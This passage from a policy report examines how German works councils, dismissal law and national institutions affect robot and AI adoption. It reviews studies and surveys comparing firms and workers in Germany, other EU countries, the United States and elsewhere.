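An employer that wants to introduce an AI system can therefore usually do so, though later than planned and on negotiated terms. The procedure resembles the arbitration over new cargo equipment on the American East Coast, but it covers almost every subject the law lists, and no union had to strike to win it. An American insurer without a union contract can introduce an AI system without its workers' consent.

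### Why consent might discourage investment, or encourage it

Economists have often expected rights like these to discourage employers from investing, because of the same hold-up risk that port employers face once they have paid for cranes. Suppose a machine costs 100, has no resale value and will save the firm 130 over its life. Before the purchase, the firm and its workers have 30 to share. Afterwards the 100 is gone, so workers who can disrupt production can bargain over the full 130. If the firm expects them to get half, it won't buy the machine, because it would recover only 65 of the 100 it spent.

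German law removes much of this risk. Councils cannot strike, and they cannot negotiate over pay that collective agreements normally set. Either side can cancel a works agreement at three months' notice, but on subjects where the conciliation committee can make a binding decision, the old terms stay in force until new ones replace them. A council therefore cannot switch off a system by cancelling the agreement that governs it. A firm that rents AI software by the month also has less to lose than one that buys a crane, although it cannot recover what it spends on connecting the software to its records and training staff to use it.

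Delay is harder to dismiss. If the claims system would save the insurer 10 a month, five months of talks cost it 50 in lost savings, even if the council asks for nothing. Delay is probably a bigger problem for AI than for robots, because a newer generation of the product may be out by the time the parties sign an agreement.

The argument for the opposite effect is that a council that can bargain over job security makes it safer for workers to share what they know and to spend months learning a system that only their firm uses. A claims handler, for example, knows which questions customers misunderstand and which rules everyone ignores, but has good reason to keep quiet if this knowledge will help a machine take over the job. *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) traces the argument to the economists Richard Freeman and Edward Lazear.

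Worker representation could also increase automation for reasons other than cooperation. If it raises wages or makes staff harder to dismiss, machines become cheaper by comparison. An employer may also buy robots to weaken a workforce that strikes. A high rate of automation therefore doesn't by itself show that cooperation works, so researchers also have to look at what happened to the workers.

### Making the employer pay for displacement

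Councils may also change which machines are worth buying. Suppose an employer can install three machines that would add 10, 50 and 100 to its profits, and each would cost the workers it displaces 60 in lost earnings. The first two would cost workers more than they add to profits, but an employer that bears none of the workers' loss will install them anyway. Economists call such machines "so-so" technologies because they displace many people while raising productivity only a little.

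| What the employer pays for | Machines it installs | Employer's gain | Workers' loss | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the workers' loss | 10, 50 and 100 | 160 | 180 | −20 |
| Half of it | 50 and 100 | 90 | 60 | +30 |
| All of it | 100 | 40 | 0 | +40 |
| All of it, with the option to retrain | 50 and 100 | 70 | 0 | +70 |

An employer that must pay for workers' losses never adopts the machine worth 10 and always adopts the machine worth 100. It adopts the machine worth 50 only if retraining reduces those losses enough. In the last row, the employer can spend 25 on courses that reduce the workers' loss from 60 to 15. Displacement then costs it 40 per machine instead of 60, so the machine worth 50 becomes profitable. An employer that pays nothing for displacement could offer the same courses, but it has no financial reason to spend 25 to save workers 45.

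This works only if the charge rises with the harm. Suppose negotiations cost an employer 15 for every new system, harmful or not. The employer would then also drop a translation tool that is worth 10 and displaces nobody. Social plans come close to a charge on harm, while long talks about harmless software work more like a flat fee. A country can have both, and whether councils improve automation or merely reduce it depends on which is larger.

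### What happened when German factories bought robots

Findeisen and colleagues studied plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They paired production workers at these plants with workers at similarly sized plants that had never used robots, matching them on sex, broad occupation and industry, and on similar pay and experience. Either both plants in a pair had a works council or neither did. The sample covered 17,721 people in 718 plants, all of whom had worked there for at least two years before the robots came. The researchers estimated how robots affected careers at plants with and without a council, then compared the two effects.

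At plants with a council, workers exposed to robots were about 4 percentage points more likely to stay with their employer than their counterparts at plants without robots. That is a large effect, given that about 12 per cent of production workers left within three years. Workers exposed to robots at plants without a council saw no such gain, and after three years their chance of having a job anywhere had fallen by about 1 percentage point.

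Older workers benefited most, mainly because younger people who lost their jobs found new ones easily. Having a council raised the share of workers aged 55 and over who were still in work somewhere by about 2 percentage points. Workers in routine manual jobs earned about 3.5 per cent more with a council, because councils prevented the pay cuts that such workers suffered in plants without one. Councils improved retention only where plants could easily find replacements, because employers kept their staff anyway where labour was scarce.

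Findeisen and colleagues also compared first-time robot buyers with and without councils, using a smaller set of plants. They describe these comparisons as patterns and do not claim to have identified causes. Both groups had about the same number of robots per worker, but the share of robots that worked behind a fence was 17 points higher in plants with councils. The researchers take this as a sign of quality because fenced robots tend to be larger and more productive. The share of employees receiving training was also higher in plants with councils, by about 5 points before the robots came, 14.5 points around installation, and 7 points afterwards. Value added per worker was about 12 per cent higher in plants with councils before adoption and 30 per cent higher after it.

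This resembles the last row of the table, where an employer that pays for displacement picks better machines and retrains people, but the evidence is weaker than the resemblance suggests. The productivity estimate for the years before adoption is so imprecise that much of the apparent increase could be noise. A fence is also an uncertain sign of quality, because a council with a say over safety might favor fences for safety alone. Above all, employees do not set up councils at random, and plants with councils tend to be larger and more productive anyway. The retention result held after controlling for plant size and for simultaneous investments in buildings and computers, although in some of these checks the effect built up later and was less precise.

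Findeisen and colleagues also found no difference between plants with and without councils in the probability of using or newly adopting robots. This fits the theory badly, because if councils raise the threshold for a machine to be worth buying, plants with councils should buy robots less often. Perhaps few plants consider robots that are barely worth having, so a higher threshold rarely changes the decision. Or the information and training that come with a council may make some additional robots worthwhile, offsetting those that displacement costs rule out. The data cannot separate these explanations.

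Keeping existing staff may also disadvantage people looking for work. Total employment developed similarly in robot-buying plants with and without councils, but those with councils hired significantly fewer people around the time of adoption and retrained the workers they had.

### Europe, Italy and a German exception

Belloc and colleagues looked beyond Germany, using a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 workplaces with at least ten employees across every EU country. About a quarter had an official body representing staff, whether a union, a works council or a joint committee. They found that, allowing for country, industry, size, age, workforce and competition, workplaces with such a body were 1.4 percentage points more likely to use robots and 3.8 points more likely to use data analytics. Only 7 per cent of all workplaces used robots, so the 1.4-point difference is about a fifth of the overall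 rate. About 45 per cent used data analytics, a loose category that some managers may have taken to include fairly ordinary software.

In the survey, the link was no stronger where workers had struck in the past, which counts against the idea that employers automate to escape conflict. It largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for the representatives' influence on training, work organisation and working time. That suggests representation works through those channels, although a single survey can't show which came first.

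Italy allows a firmer test because employees gain the right to set up a representative body once their firm has more than 15 employees, and firms just above and just below that size should otherwise be much alike. Belloc and colleagues compared these firms and estimated that representation raised purchases of advanced digital tools by 6 points and had no clear effect on robots. Training and process innovation increased, while hiring, departures and the mix of workers did not change. The researchers tried to account for other Italian regulations that change at around this size, but their estimates varied with the method. The result applies to firms with about 15 employees and may not hold for much larger ones, such as carmakers.

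A German study by Genz and colleagues (2019), summarised by Belloc and colleagues, found the opposite for digital technology. Plants with works councils used less of it than plants without them. But where many employees did physically demanding work, and so had something to gain from the new equipment, councils were associated with more use.

Jäger and colleagues found that giving employees seats on German supervisory boards, another form of worker power, increased investment in physical capital and left wages unchanged. This gives little support to the fear of hold-up, in which firms invest less because they expect workers to use their power to capture the returns.

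### Dismissal law and strikes

Studies that compare whole countries or industries disagree more sharply. Traverso, Vatiero and Zaccaria (2022), in *Robots and Labor Regulation*, compared 19 Western countries between 2006 and 2016 and found fewer robots where the law made dismissal harder. They argue that strict rules make investment riskier because a firm cannot easily adjust its workforce if the investment fails. Giorgio Presidente, in a 2020 study that Belloc and colleagues describe, found more robots in industries and countries where workers had recently gone on strike more. He argues that labour-friendly institutions push employers towards robots, especially in industries with large unrecoverable investments, where strikes do the most damage.

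Both explanations involve hold-up, but they predict opposite results because a robot can either strengthen or weaken workers' bargaining position. If a machine needs skilled operators, they can idle valuable equipment by stopping work, so a firm that fears hold-up will hesitate to buy it. If the machine runs nearly unattended, fewer people can stop production, so the same fear is a reason to buy it. Similarly, an AI system that helps claims handlers write letters leaves them with their bargaining power, while one that settles claims alone takes much of it away.

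Strict dismissal law can also both discourage and encourage automation within a single firm. It makes replacing current staff with machines expensive, but it also makes each new hire a longer commitment, so a growing firm may prefer to buy a machine. A firm with an ageing workforce can automate jobs as people retire and avoid dismissals altogether. The law's average effect in a country depends on how many firms are shrinking, growing or have ageing workforces, and statistics for 19 countries cannot easily separate these cases.

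The type of technology may help reconcile the plant-level studies. German councils have a right of consent over equipment that can monitor staff, which usually covers digital systems that collect data on work. A fenced-off welding robot may collect little or no data on the people around it. This difference may explain why Genz and colleagues found that councils slow the adoption of some software, while Findeisen and colleagues found that they leave robot purchases alone. The Italian result does not contradict this, since a firm with 15 employees can settle most questions in one meeting. However, these are explanations after the fact, and nobody has tested them together.

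The studies also address different questions. Findeisen and colleagues mostly studied what happens to workers once a plant has robots, Belloc and colleagues studied whether a workplace uses a technology at all, and the cross-country work covers how many robots an entire industry buys. A council can protect jobs during automation without affecting how much automation there is.

### AI in firms with councils

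*The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on AI. It reports two surveys by the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin research centre, which covered 385 German firms in 2024 and 440 in 2025. All the firms had at least 50 employees and a works council, and were in manufacturing, energy or service industries with good prospects for AI. Interviewers spoke to a manager at each firm and to a council member at more than half of them.

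The share of firms regularly using at least one AI application rose from 50 to 62 per cent, though part of this rise may come from a change in the sample. Among the 160 firms that took part in both years, use grew by only a point in administration and in sales, but by 11 points in research and development and by 7 in production.

Specialised agreements on AI also spread. The number of surveyed firms with one rose from 4 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, and from 2 to 12 among firms surveyed in both years. Still, only about 13 per cent of the firms whose council took part in 2025 had one. Some of the others rely on broader agreements about computer systems, which also became more common.

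Councils with legal rights over new technology did not always have a say in practice. About half of the councils described a cooperative relationship, in which management regularly involved them. In 2025, 53 per cent took part in introducing new technology, but only 35 per cent had a role in planning it, when the important choices are still open. The other half reported no regular involvement, and they fought with management over how long trials should last, who could bring in experts, and what managers could do with performance data. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack found both patterns in every industry, with cooperation somewhat more common in larger firms.

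The right to an expert has had less effect than its wording suggests. Only 16 per cent of councils had used it in 2024 and 17 per cent in 2025. Over the same period, the share reporting disputes over which systems count as AI rose from 22 to 28 per cent. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suspect that money is one reason for these disputes, since classing a tool as AI can oblige the employer to pay for an expert. Councils did become better informed. The share whose members felt they had enough information from management to understand the AI in use rose from 25 to 37 per cent, and the share that had done nothing to build expertise fell from 70 to 51 per cent.

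Managers and councils mostly agreed about jobs. About two-thirds saw no effect on employment, and a third expected or saw a slight decline. Among firms that reported higher productivity from AI, 82 per cent had used the time saved to improve products or eliminate errors, 70 per cent to cut overtime and 40 per cent to reduce staff. These figures come from managers, who may be more willing to report better products than job cuts.

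The surveys cannot show whether councils are responsible for this fairly gentle record, or for the 38 per cent of firms with no AI in regular use, because every firm surveyed had a council. To learn whether councils speed up or slow down AI, researchers would need to compare these firms with similar ones that have no council, as Findeisen and colleagues did for robots. The contrast between cooperative and conflict-ridden firms is informative, but it does not establish cause. Employees accepted AI more readily where management involved the council, which could mean that involvement builds trust, or that firms whose staff already trust management find it easier to involve the council. Comparing Germany's adoption rate with other countries' would not settle the matter either, since those countries differ in much besides their councils.

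### The dispute over speed

German employers think the procedures take too long. In September 2026 they called for limits on council involvement and faster decisions in certain cases, to give them more freedom in crises and restructuring, according to *Arbeitgeber* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa-AFX. IG Metall replied that councils protect employees' health and rights and that the law should strengthen them, as Rhein-Zeitung's *IG Metall* (2026) reported. According to Covington, the governing coalition wants employers to be able to introduce AI more easily and quickly while respecting codetermination, and expects employers' associations and unions to propose how. By December the two sides' national federations had agreed on a common position on the economic opportunities of AI but not on the role of codetermination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung*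 (2026).

Evidence on how long works councils delay AI is scarce, and the Weizenbaum findings do not include the length of negotiations. They do suggest that general complaints about codetermination overlook management's part in the problem, since in many firms management leaves the council out and then faces disputes that earlier involvement might have avoided. A council that learns of a system only when it goes live still has the right to seek an injunction.

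The government has moved faster on dismissal. A draft law from November 2026 would allow fixed-term contracts without a stated reason to run for up to four years, for people hired before the end of 2030, and would loosen protection against dismissal for high earners (Knauth, 2026, *Schweitzer will Arbeitsrecht reformieren*). The cabinet approved the longer fixed terms the same month, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Kabinettsbeschluss* (2026). The draft also strengthens codetermination, which Schulze (2026), in *Der Minister gibt, der Minister nimmt*, describes as the other half of a trade. Longer fixed terms reduce what an employer pays to end a job. An insurer that staffs its claims department with people on four-year contracts could let the contracts expire when the AI is ready and owe little or nothing for displacing them. The councils would keep their right to consent, but the insurer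 would have much less financial reason to retrain those workers.

### Whose safety a council protects

Works councils protect the employees who elect them. Their right to withhold consent is most effective against surveillance, because an employer cannot lawfully switch on a monitoring system while talks continue. They can make dismissals more expensive and, judging by evidence on robot adoption, less common. They can also address workload and stress through their rights over workplace health. Council members worry somewhat more than managers that AI will make work more intense, expose individual performance and leave employees less discretion, although most members in the Weizenbaum surveys expected little change.

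The protection is weaker for everyone else. The council does not represent customers whose claims the Munich insurer's system wrongly rejects, contractors who label the documents, or applicants who are not hired because a retrained employee fills the job. The Act requires councils to promote safety and environmental protection, but only within the establishment. Workers in the many small firms without a council can still turn to general labour and data protection law, but they have nobody to negotiate the terms of a new system for them.

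Protecting staff can conflict with protecting customers. A log of which handler approved which draft would help the insurer discover that handlers were accepting the AI's mistakes without reading the drafts, but it would also let the insurer rank handlers by speed. An agreement can keep the log for audits and forbid its use in appraisals. If the council refused all logging, errors would be harder to trace.

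Works councils have no say in how developers train or release the most capable models, and some risks within the workplace are too widespread for one council to handle. Klengel (2026), who directs a labour law institute at the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation, writes in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen* that councils do their best to limit the risks of AI for their workforces, but that standards above company level will be indispensable in the medium term.

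## Why firms in some countries adopt AI sooner

Works councils alone probably explain little about why firms in some countries adopt AI sooner. A German employer often has to negotiate with its works council before deploying an AI system, while an American employer without a union contract can deploy one immediately. However, German plants with councils bought robots about as often as plants without them. In Hall and Soskice's broader theory, a country's rules on hiring, training and finance together determine which new technologies its firms handle well.

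### The case for liberal economies

Hall and Soskice distinguish radical innovation, which greatly changes what a firm makes or how it makes it, from incremental innovation, which improves what the firm already does. A biotechnology company innovates radically when it develops a new class of drug, while a machine-tool maker innovates incrementally when it makes its lathes slightly more accurate every year.

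A coordinated economy suits a lathe maker. Its workers have long training and secure jobs, so they notice possible improvements and can suggest them with little fear, and its investors will wait for the results. The same arrangements hinder a firm that wants to drop a product line and start again with different people, which is easier in a liberal economy. A start-up there can hire specialists from other companies and dismiss them if the project fails. The specialists accept this risk because their general skills can get them another job. The start-up can also raise venture capital from investors who take part ownership of young companies, expecting most to fail and a few to make up the losses.

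To test the claim, Hall and Soskice compared German and American patents at the European Patent Office across thirty classes of technology in 1983–84 and 1993–94. German firms specialised in mechanical engineering, transport, consumer durables and machine tools, fields that mostly advance in small steps. American firms showed a nearly opposite pattern, specialising in biotechnology, semiconductors, medical engineering and telecommunications.

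Evidence from two countries is weak support for a theory about two groups of countries. *Empirical Evidence Against Varieties of Capitalism's Theory of Technological Innovation* (Taylor, 2004) used several decades of patents from all the countries in both groups. It counted how often later patents cited each one, on the assumption that a heavily cited patent probably opened up a new line of work. The liberal group looked more radical only when it included the United States. The remaining liberal countries, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, did no better than the coordinated countries.

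If flexible hiring and large stock markets cause radical innovation, they should do so in Britain and Canada as well as the United States. Taylor's result suggests that something else about the United States matters, such as its size, research universities or public spending on science. A defender of the theory could reply that the test is harsh, because dropping the United States removes most of the liberal group's inventions. But Soskice's later work partly accepts that the United States is different, since it treats the country as the source of radical innovation for all the advanced economies.

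### Skills for using what others invent

Patents record inventions, and most firms that adopt AI don't invent anything. A bank in Leeds can buy and use an AI system without holding a patent, but it needs people who can connect the system to its records and adapt its work to the system.

Ding (2024), in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, builds a theory on this distinction. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, keeps improving and has uses in almost every industry, provided users reorganise their work. Ding argues that the larger gains come from spreading such a technology across the whole economy, whereas a common view is that the country that dominates the new industry collects the profits and pulls ahead. In Ding's account, this spread depends on how many ordinary engineers a country has who can adapt the technology to particular jobs. The necessary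 institutions include technical colleges, professional associations that set common standards, and links between universities and firms.

Ding's evidence is mostly historical. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States became the richest industrial power, partly because it trained mechanical engineers widely and its factories adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts sooner than others. In the 1980s Japan seemed likely to overtake the United States through its strength in consumer electronics and memory chips, but American firms used computers more widely, helped by universities that had quickly expanded computer science teaching.

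Ding's theory has different implications for AI from Hall and Soskice's. It emphasizes how widespread engineering skills are, and they can be widespread in a coordinated economy. AI may need fewer engineers than earlier technologies did for tasks like drafting emails, because anyone who can write a sentence can use a chatbot. But a system that reads claims, looks up policies and updates an insurer's database still needs people to connect the parts and find out why they fail.

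### Comparing workers in seven countries

The best comparative evidence on AI at work comes from *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which covers two liberal economies (the United States and Britain), three coordinated ones (Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands) and two that fit neither type (France and Italy). The researchers surveyed about 5,000 people per country in May and June 2025 and about 3,000 in January and February 2026, all of them in work the previous week. They defined generative AI, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?"

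In early 2026, 43 per cent of American workers said yes, compared with an average of 32 per cent in the six European countries. The European figures ranged from 26 per cent in Italy to 36 per cent in Britain. The American share had grown by 3.6 percentage points since mid-2025, more than in any other country, while the shares in Germany, France and Italy had grown by about a point or less.

Respondents also reported how many days they had used AI in the past week and for how long each day. Americans spent 5.2 per cent of all working hours using it, or about two hours of a forty-hour week, averaged over users and non-users. That was roughly double the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy. The United States is therefore further ahead in how heavily people use AI than in how many people use it.

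The survey drew its respondents from a commercial online panel, whose members are probably more comfortable with computers than other workers are. The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's workforce, and their American figures for ChatGPT agree with a survey that recruited people by post. Their figures for France, Sweden and the Netherlands come within four points of those from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, but the two sources differ by about 10 points for Germany and 12.5 for Italy, which is as large as the average gap between Europe and the United States. Respondents may also overlook AI that works in the background, such as the summaries in a search engine, so all the figures are probably too low.

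### Why surveys of firms disagree

Governments also ask firms whether they use AI, and the answers depend heavily on the question. Until November 2025 the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" during a two-week period. Eurostat has a separate question about AI used in production, so the two surveys can be compared. In early 2025, 7 per cent of American firms and 4 per cent of EU firms used AI in production. The share was higher in Sweden (9 per cent) and Austria than in the United States.

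If a survey covers only AI used in production, it may miss some users. A hotel that uses AI to write advertisements or sort invoices could reasonably say it doesn't use AI in production. When Eurostat counted AI used for any business purpose, the share of EU firms using it rose to 20 per cent.

In November 2025 the Census Bureau broadened its question about AI use to cover all business functions, and 17 per cent of American firms said they used AI, which would put the United States slightly behind the EU average from earlier that year. Bick and colleagues doubt this. In Europe, the share of a country's firms using AI in production predicts the share using it for anything well, and if the relationship holds in the United States, about 34 per cent of American firms were using AI. The Census Bureau probably gets a lower figure because it asks one general question of whoever fills in the form,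 while Eurostat lists eight technologies and asks for the person in charge of computing. Eurostat also leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but the difference remains when the American figures leave them out too.

At the other extreme, 78 per cent of the senior executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed in the United States, and 65 per cent in Germany, said their firms used AI. Large firms were heavily overrepresented in the American sample, and the researchers asked executives about their personal use first, which may have influenced their answers about their firms.

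| What counts as use | Period | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker uses generative AI for the job | Early 2026 | 43% | 32% on average in six countries |
| Share of all working hours spent using it | Early 2026 | 5.2% | 1.5% to 2.8% |
| A firm uses AI to produce goods or services | Early 2025 | 7% | 4% in the EU, 9% in Sweden |
| A firm uses AI for any purpose | 2025 | 17% measured, 34% projected | 20% in the EU, over 35% in Denmark, Finland and Sweden |
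| An executive reports that the firm uses AI | Various | 78% | 65% in Germany |

American workers clearly use AI more than European workers do. It is uncertain whether AI use is also more common among American firms, and the answer changes with the wording of the question. A claim that one country is ahead on firm adoption therefore means little unless the question is also given.

### Splitting the gap into parts

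AI tools cost about the same in Europe and the United States, so price does not explain the difference in AI adoption among workers. Bick and colleagues first used a standard statistical method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, to estimate how much of the difference arises because the two regions have different kinds of workers and firms.

Suppose country A has 60 office workers and 40 waiters, and 60 per cent of the office workers and 20 per cent of the waiters use AI, which makes 44 users per 100 workers. Country B has 40 office workers and 60 waiters, and 50 per cent of the office workers and 15 per cent of the waiters use AI, which makes 29. If country B's workers kept their jobs but used AI at country A's rates, 36 of them would use it. Country B's mix of jobs therefore accounts for 8 points of the 15-point gap, and the other 7 arise because its workers use AI less than country A's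 workers in the same jobs.

The average gap in the share of AI users between the United States and six European countries was 10.9 percentage points. Differences in education, age, sex, occupation, industry and firm size together accounted for 6.1 points of it, or 55 per cent. Occupation, industry and firm size mattered about twice as much as education, age and sex. With the American mix of workers and firms, Sweden would have nearly the same share of AI users as the United States. Given its own mix, Britain should use more AI than the United States, but it uses less.

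Bick and colleagues then added whether a worker's employer encouraged the use of AI. In the United States 48 per cent of workers reported encouragement, compared with 24 per cent in France and Italy. The St. Louis Fed's *Why Does AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries?* (2026) reports that composition and encouragement together account for more than 95 per cent of the gap in five of the six countries. The exception is again Britain, where about a third of the gap remains unexplained.

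The effects of composition and encouragement overlap, so the 55 per cent explained by composition does not leave 45 per cent for encouragement. Large firms and technology companies encourage AI more than small restaurants do, so a model without encouragement attributes its effect to size and industry. When the model includes both, encouragement alone accounts for about 80 per cent of the average gap, or about two-thirds in an earlier version of the analysis.

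A country's mix of industries also depends partly on its institutions. In Hall and Soskice's theory, institutions lead countries to specialise in different industries, and the United States has a large software industry partly because of its venture capital. Holding industry constant therefore removes some of the effect that the theory describes. The 55 per cent measures how much of the gap comes from the work Americans do, but doesn't explain why they do that work.

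### What makes an employer encourage AI

Among workers whose employer provided neither training nor AI tools, 47 per cent of those encouraged to use AI did so, compared with 10 per cent of those who were not encouraged. Workers given AI tools were also more likely to use AI, but this link was weaker. Training made no difference to use once the researchers accounted for encouragement and tools.

Encouragement to use AI was more common in firms that reward good performance, promote on merit and act on poor performance. Bick and colleagues combined workers' answers about these three practices into an index, and found that a rise of one standard deviation (roughly from an average firm to one that scores higher than five in six) went with 9.6 points more AI use. The index stopped predicting AI use once the researchers accounted for encouragement, tools and training, which suggests that well-managed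 firms use AI more because they provide these things. Among British firms in 2023, 20 per cent of the best-managed tenth used AI, compared with 2 per cent of the worst-managed tenth.

Silicon Continent's *What explains heterogeneity in AI adoption?*, an essay on the same findings, traces differences in management to national institutions. Stronger competition in the United States drives badly managed firms out of business sooner. Family members are more likely to manage firms in Europe, especially in the south. Strict rules on dismissal make it harder to reward strong performers and deal with weak ones, and the index measures almost exactly these practices. The essay treats Italy as the extreme case, citing work by Bruno Pellegrino and Luigi Zingales. They argue that Italian firms choose managers for loyalty because contracts are hard to enforce and personal connections matter, and that these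 managers failed to make good use of computers in the 1990s and 2000s.

If this is right, national institutions such as laws and markets influence how firms manage people, which influences whether managers encourage AI use, which in turn influences whether workers use it. A German manager who must settle the rules with a works council may also hesitate to urge staff to experiment before the talks finish, though none of the researchers measured that hesitation.

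There is good evidence that national institutions don't rigidly determine how well firms use technology. Earlier research by Nick Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen found that European subsidiaries of American multinationals score higher on management and get more out of computers than other firms in Europe. These subsidiaries operate under European labour law, so the law doesn't prevent whatever their managers do differently, and other European firms could presumably do it too.

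None of these links is shown to be causal. Workers reported their employer's encouragement and their own AI use in the same survey, and people who use AI every day are more likely to notice encouragement. Employers may also start encouraging AI after seeing that many of their workers already use it. An unmeasured trait, such as curiosity among managers, could lead to both good management scores and AI use. Encouragement is also so close to adoption that it explains the gap only superficially, leaving open why some employers encourage AI more than others. An experiment that randomly assigned encouragement to firms or teams would address many of these problems, and Bick and colleagues list such work as a priority.

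Encouragement matters for safety as well as speed. A tenth of workers with no encouragement, training or tools used AI for their jobs anyway, presumably through private accounts that their employers could not monitor, as in the Hamburg case. An employer that supplies the tool can at least decide which data workers may enter and keep a record of the output. A country with low official adoption may therefore have less oversight of the AI its workers use.

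### Do dismissal rules slow AI down?

Hall and Soskice's theory emphasizes hiring and firing, but surveys of workers in seven countries cannot isolate their effect. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used Eurostat's figures on firms to examine 24 industries in 15 EU countries between 2021 and 2025. They compared industries within countries, because strict and lenient countries differ in so many other ways that comparing them directly would be unreliable.

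They reasoned that dismissal rules should matter most in industries where staff come and go often. If strict rules discourage AI adoption, industries with high turnover should lag further behind others in strict countries than in lenient ones. They took each industry's normal turnover from American data, so that European rules could not have affected the figures.

Researchers found that in industries with high turnover, strict employment rules went with a lower score on an index of seven AI technologies and with fewer firms using three or more of them. The link with the share of firms using no AI was weaker and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Strict rules may therefore hold back extensive use more than a first trial. This would make sense, because a firm can try a chatbot without reorganising its staff, but running sales, accounting and logistics with AI probably requires it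 to move or dismiss people.

The study compares industries after removing each country's average, so its result can't show whether strict countries use less AI overall. It fits the finding by Traverso and colleagues that strict countries have fewer robots, but the study describes its results as associations.

The study also gives Ding's argument some support. Where more firms employed computing specialists and trained staff in computing before the period began, more firms went on to adopt AI, and more of them used it extensively. Between 2021 and 2024, low adoption was mainly associated with firms' concerns about cost, privacy, ethics and legal uncertainty. By 2025, it was associated with firms reporting a lack of expertise, data or compatible systems. Cette and colleagues interpret this as a normal progression, in which firms first worry about a new technology and then discover that they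 can't make it work. They add that firms that adopt more AI may run into more skill shortages, so part of the link could run from adoption to shortages.

This seems to contradict Bick and colleagues' finding that AI training made no difference, but the two studies measured different things. Bick and colleagues asked workers whether their employer had trained them to use AI, while much of the European study's measure concerns whether firms have any of the specialists that Ding's theory is about.

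### Coordinated economies at the top

European data fit poorly with the idea that liberal economies adopt radical technology sooner. In 2025, the share of firms using AI for any purpose was highest in Denmark, Finland and Sweden, at more than 35 per cent in each. More than a fifth of firms in those three countries and Belgium used at least three AI technologies, compared with less than 10 per cent in France and Italy. Denmark, Finland, Sweden and Belgium are all coordinated economies. In Ireland, the EU's only liberal economy, 20 per cent of firms used AI for any purpose, the same as the EU average.

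Wealth explains some of the difference in adoption. In the European data, richer countries have more firms using AI, as they did with most earlier technologies, and the Nordic countries are among the richest. The label "coordinated" also leaves out important features of Denmark's economy. Its unions are strong, but employers can dismiss workers fairly easily, and the state gives people who lose their jobs generous benefits and retraining. A country like that may get some of the advantages of both systems.

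Figures on how intensively workers use AI partly support the theory. Sweden matches the United States in the share of firms that use AI, but Swedish workers spend about half as much of their time using it. Perhaps coordinated economies adopt new tools readily but are slow to reorganise work around them. If so, the gap should appear later in productivity rather than in the number of users. So far, American workers report saving 2.3 per cent of their hours through AI, compared with an average of 1.4 per cent in the six European countries.

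The history of electric motors is a reason to watch how firms reorganise more closely than what they buy. In Brookings' *Why is the U.S. outpacing European countries in AI adoption?*, an interview about research on that question, Adam Blandin says factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s but gained little from them until the 1920s. Early owners replaced the steam engine in the basement with one large motor and left the belts and shafts as they were. The gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

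Industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth in both Europe and the United States. In Europe, adoption 10 percentage points higher was associated with 2 to 5 percentage points more total productivity growth over the few years to 2024. In the United States, the same difference in adoption was associated with about 3 points more growth between 2022 and 2025. Bick and colleagues do not claim that AI caused this, and they found no clear link with employment. The association is similar in size in both places, which gives little support to the idea that American institutions get more productivity from each AI user.

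### Singapore, the Emirates and the limits of the rankings

Microsoft's ranking of 147 economies is very different. In the second quarter of 2026 the United Arab Emirates led, with 73.3 per cent of working-age people using generative AI, according to RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site. Singapore came second, and the American share was less than half the Emirates'. The world average was 18.8 per cent.

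Hall and Soskice's typology includes neither of the two leading countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes the leading countries' position to early investment in digital infrastructure, training and government use of AI. Small size probably helps too, since Singapore is a single city without the rural areas that lower the American average.

South Korea's rise is harder to explain by institutions. Its share grew by 6.4 points to 37.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, as Digital Today reported, and by another 3.5 points in the second, while its labour law and corporate ownership changed little. National institutions may limit how far AI spreads or affect how deeply firms use it, but they don't account for a ten-point jump in half a year.

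These figures also conflict with the worker surveys, and differences in the questions asked can't fully explain why. Bick and colleagues found that 43 per cent of American workers used AI for their jobs in early 2026. About seven in ten Americans of working age have a job, so about 30 per cent of that population should have been using AI at work. Microsoft estimated that 31.3 per cent used AI for any purpose in the same months, which would mean that very few people used it only outside work, including students, people without jobs and workers who use it only at home. Yet Bick and colleagues found that private use was more common than use at work.

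France shows the same problem in reverse. Microsoft put AI use there at 47.8 per cent in early 2026, more than 16 points above the United States. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, French workers were well behind American workers in using AI at work, and also behind in private use. At least one source must be wrong about one of the two countries. Microsoft adjusts its usage data to account for people on other devices, and that adjustment could easily be less accurate in some countries than in others. The surveys seem better for comparing workplaces because they ask people directly about their jobs, but they cover only seven countries, which do not include Singapore or the Emirates.

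Firms may not have organised themselves around AI even where many individuals use it. In a Microsoft survey reported in Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026), 66 per cent of AI users in Singapore said they were producing work they could not have done a year earlier, compared with 58 per cent worldwide. Only 24 per cent thought their leaders clearly agreed on an AI strategy, slightly below the global average of 26 per cent. This suggests that workers have contributed more than managers to Singapore's lead.

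European countries that were ahead in 2021 have mostly stayed ahead, and the standard deviation of firm adoption rates between countries has doubled since then, from 4.9 to 10.0 points. In the Brookings interview, Alexander Bick expects the poorer countries to catch up eventually, as they did with earlier technologies. If the leading countries are using these years to build up a pool of specialists and reorganise their work, the others will need to do the same in addition to adopting the software.

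## State direction: robot subsidies and China's AI Plus plan

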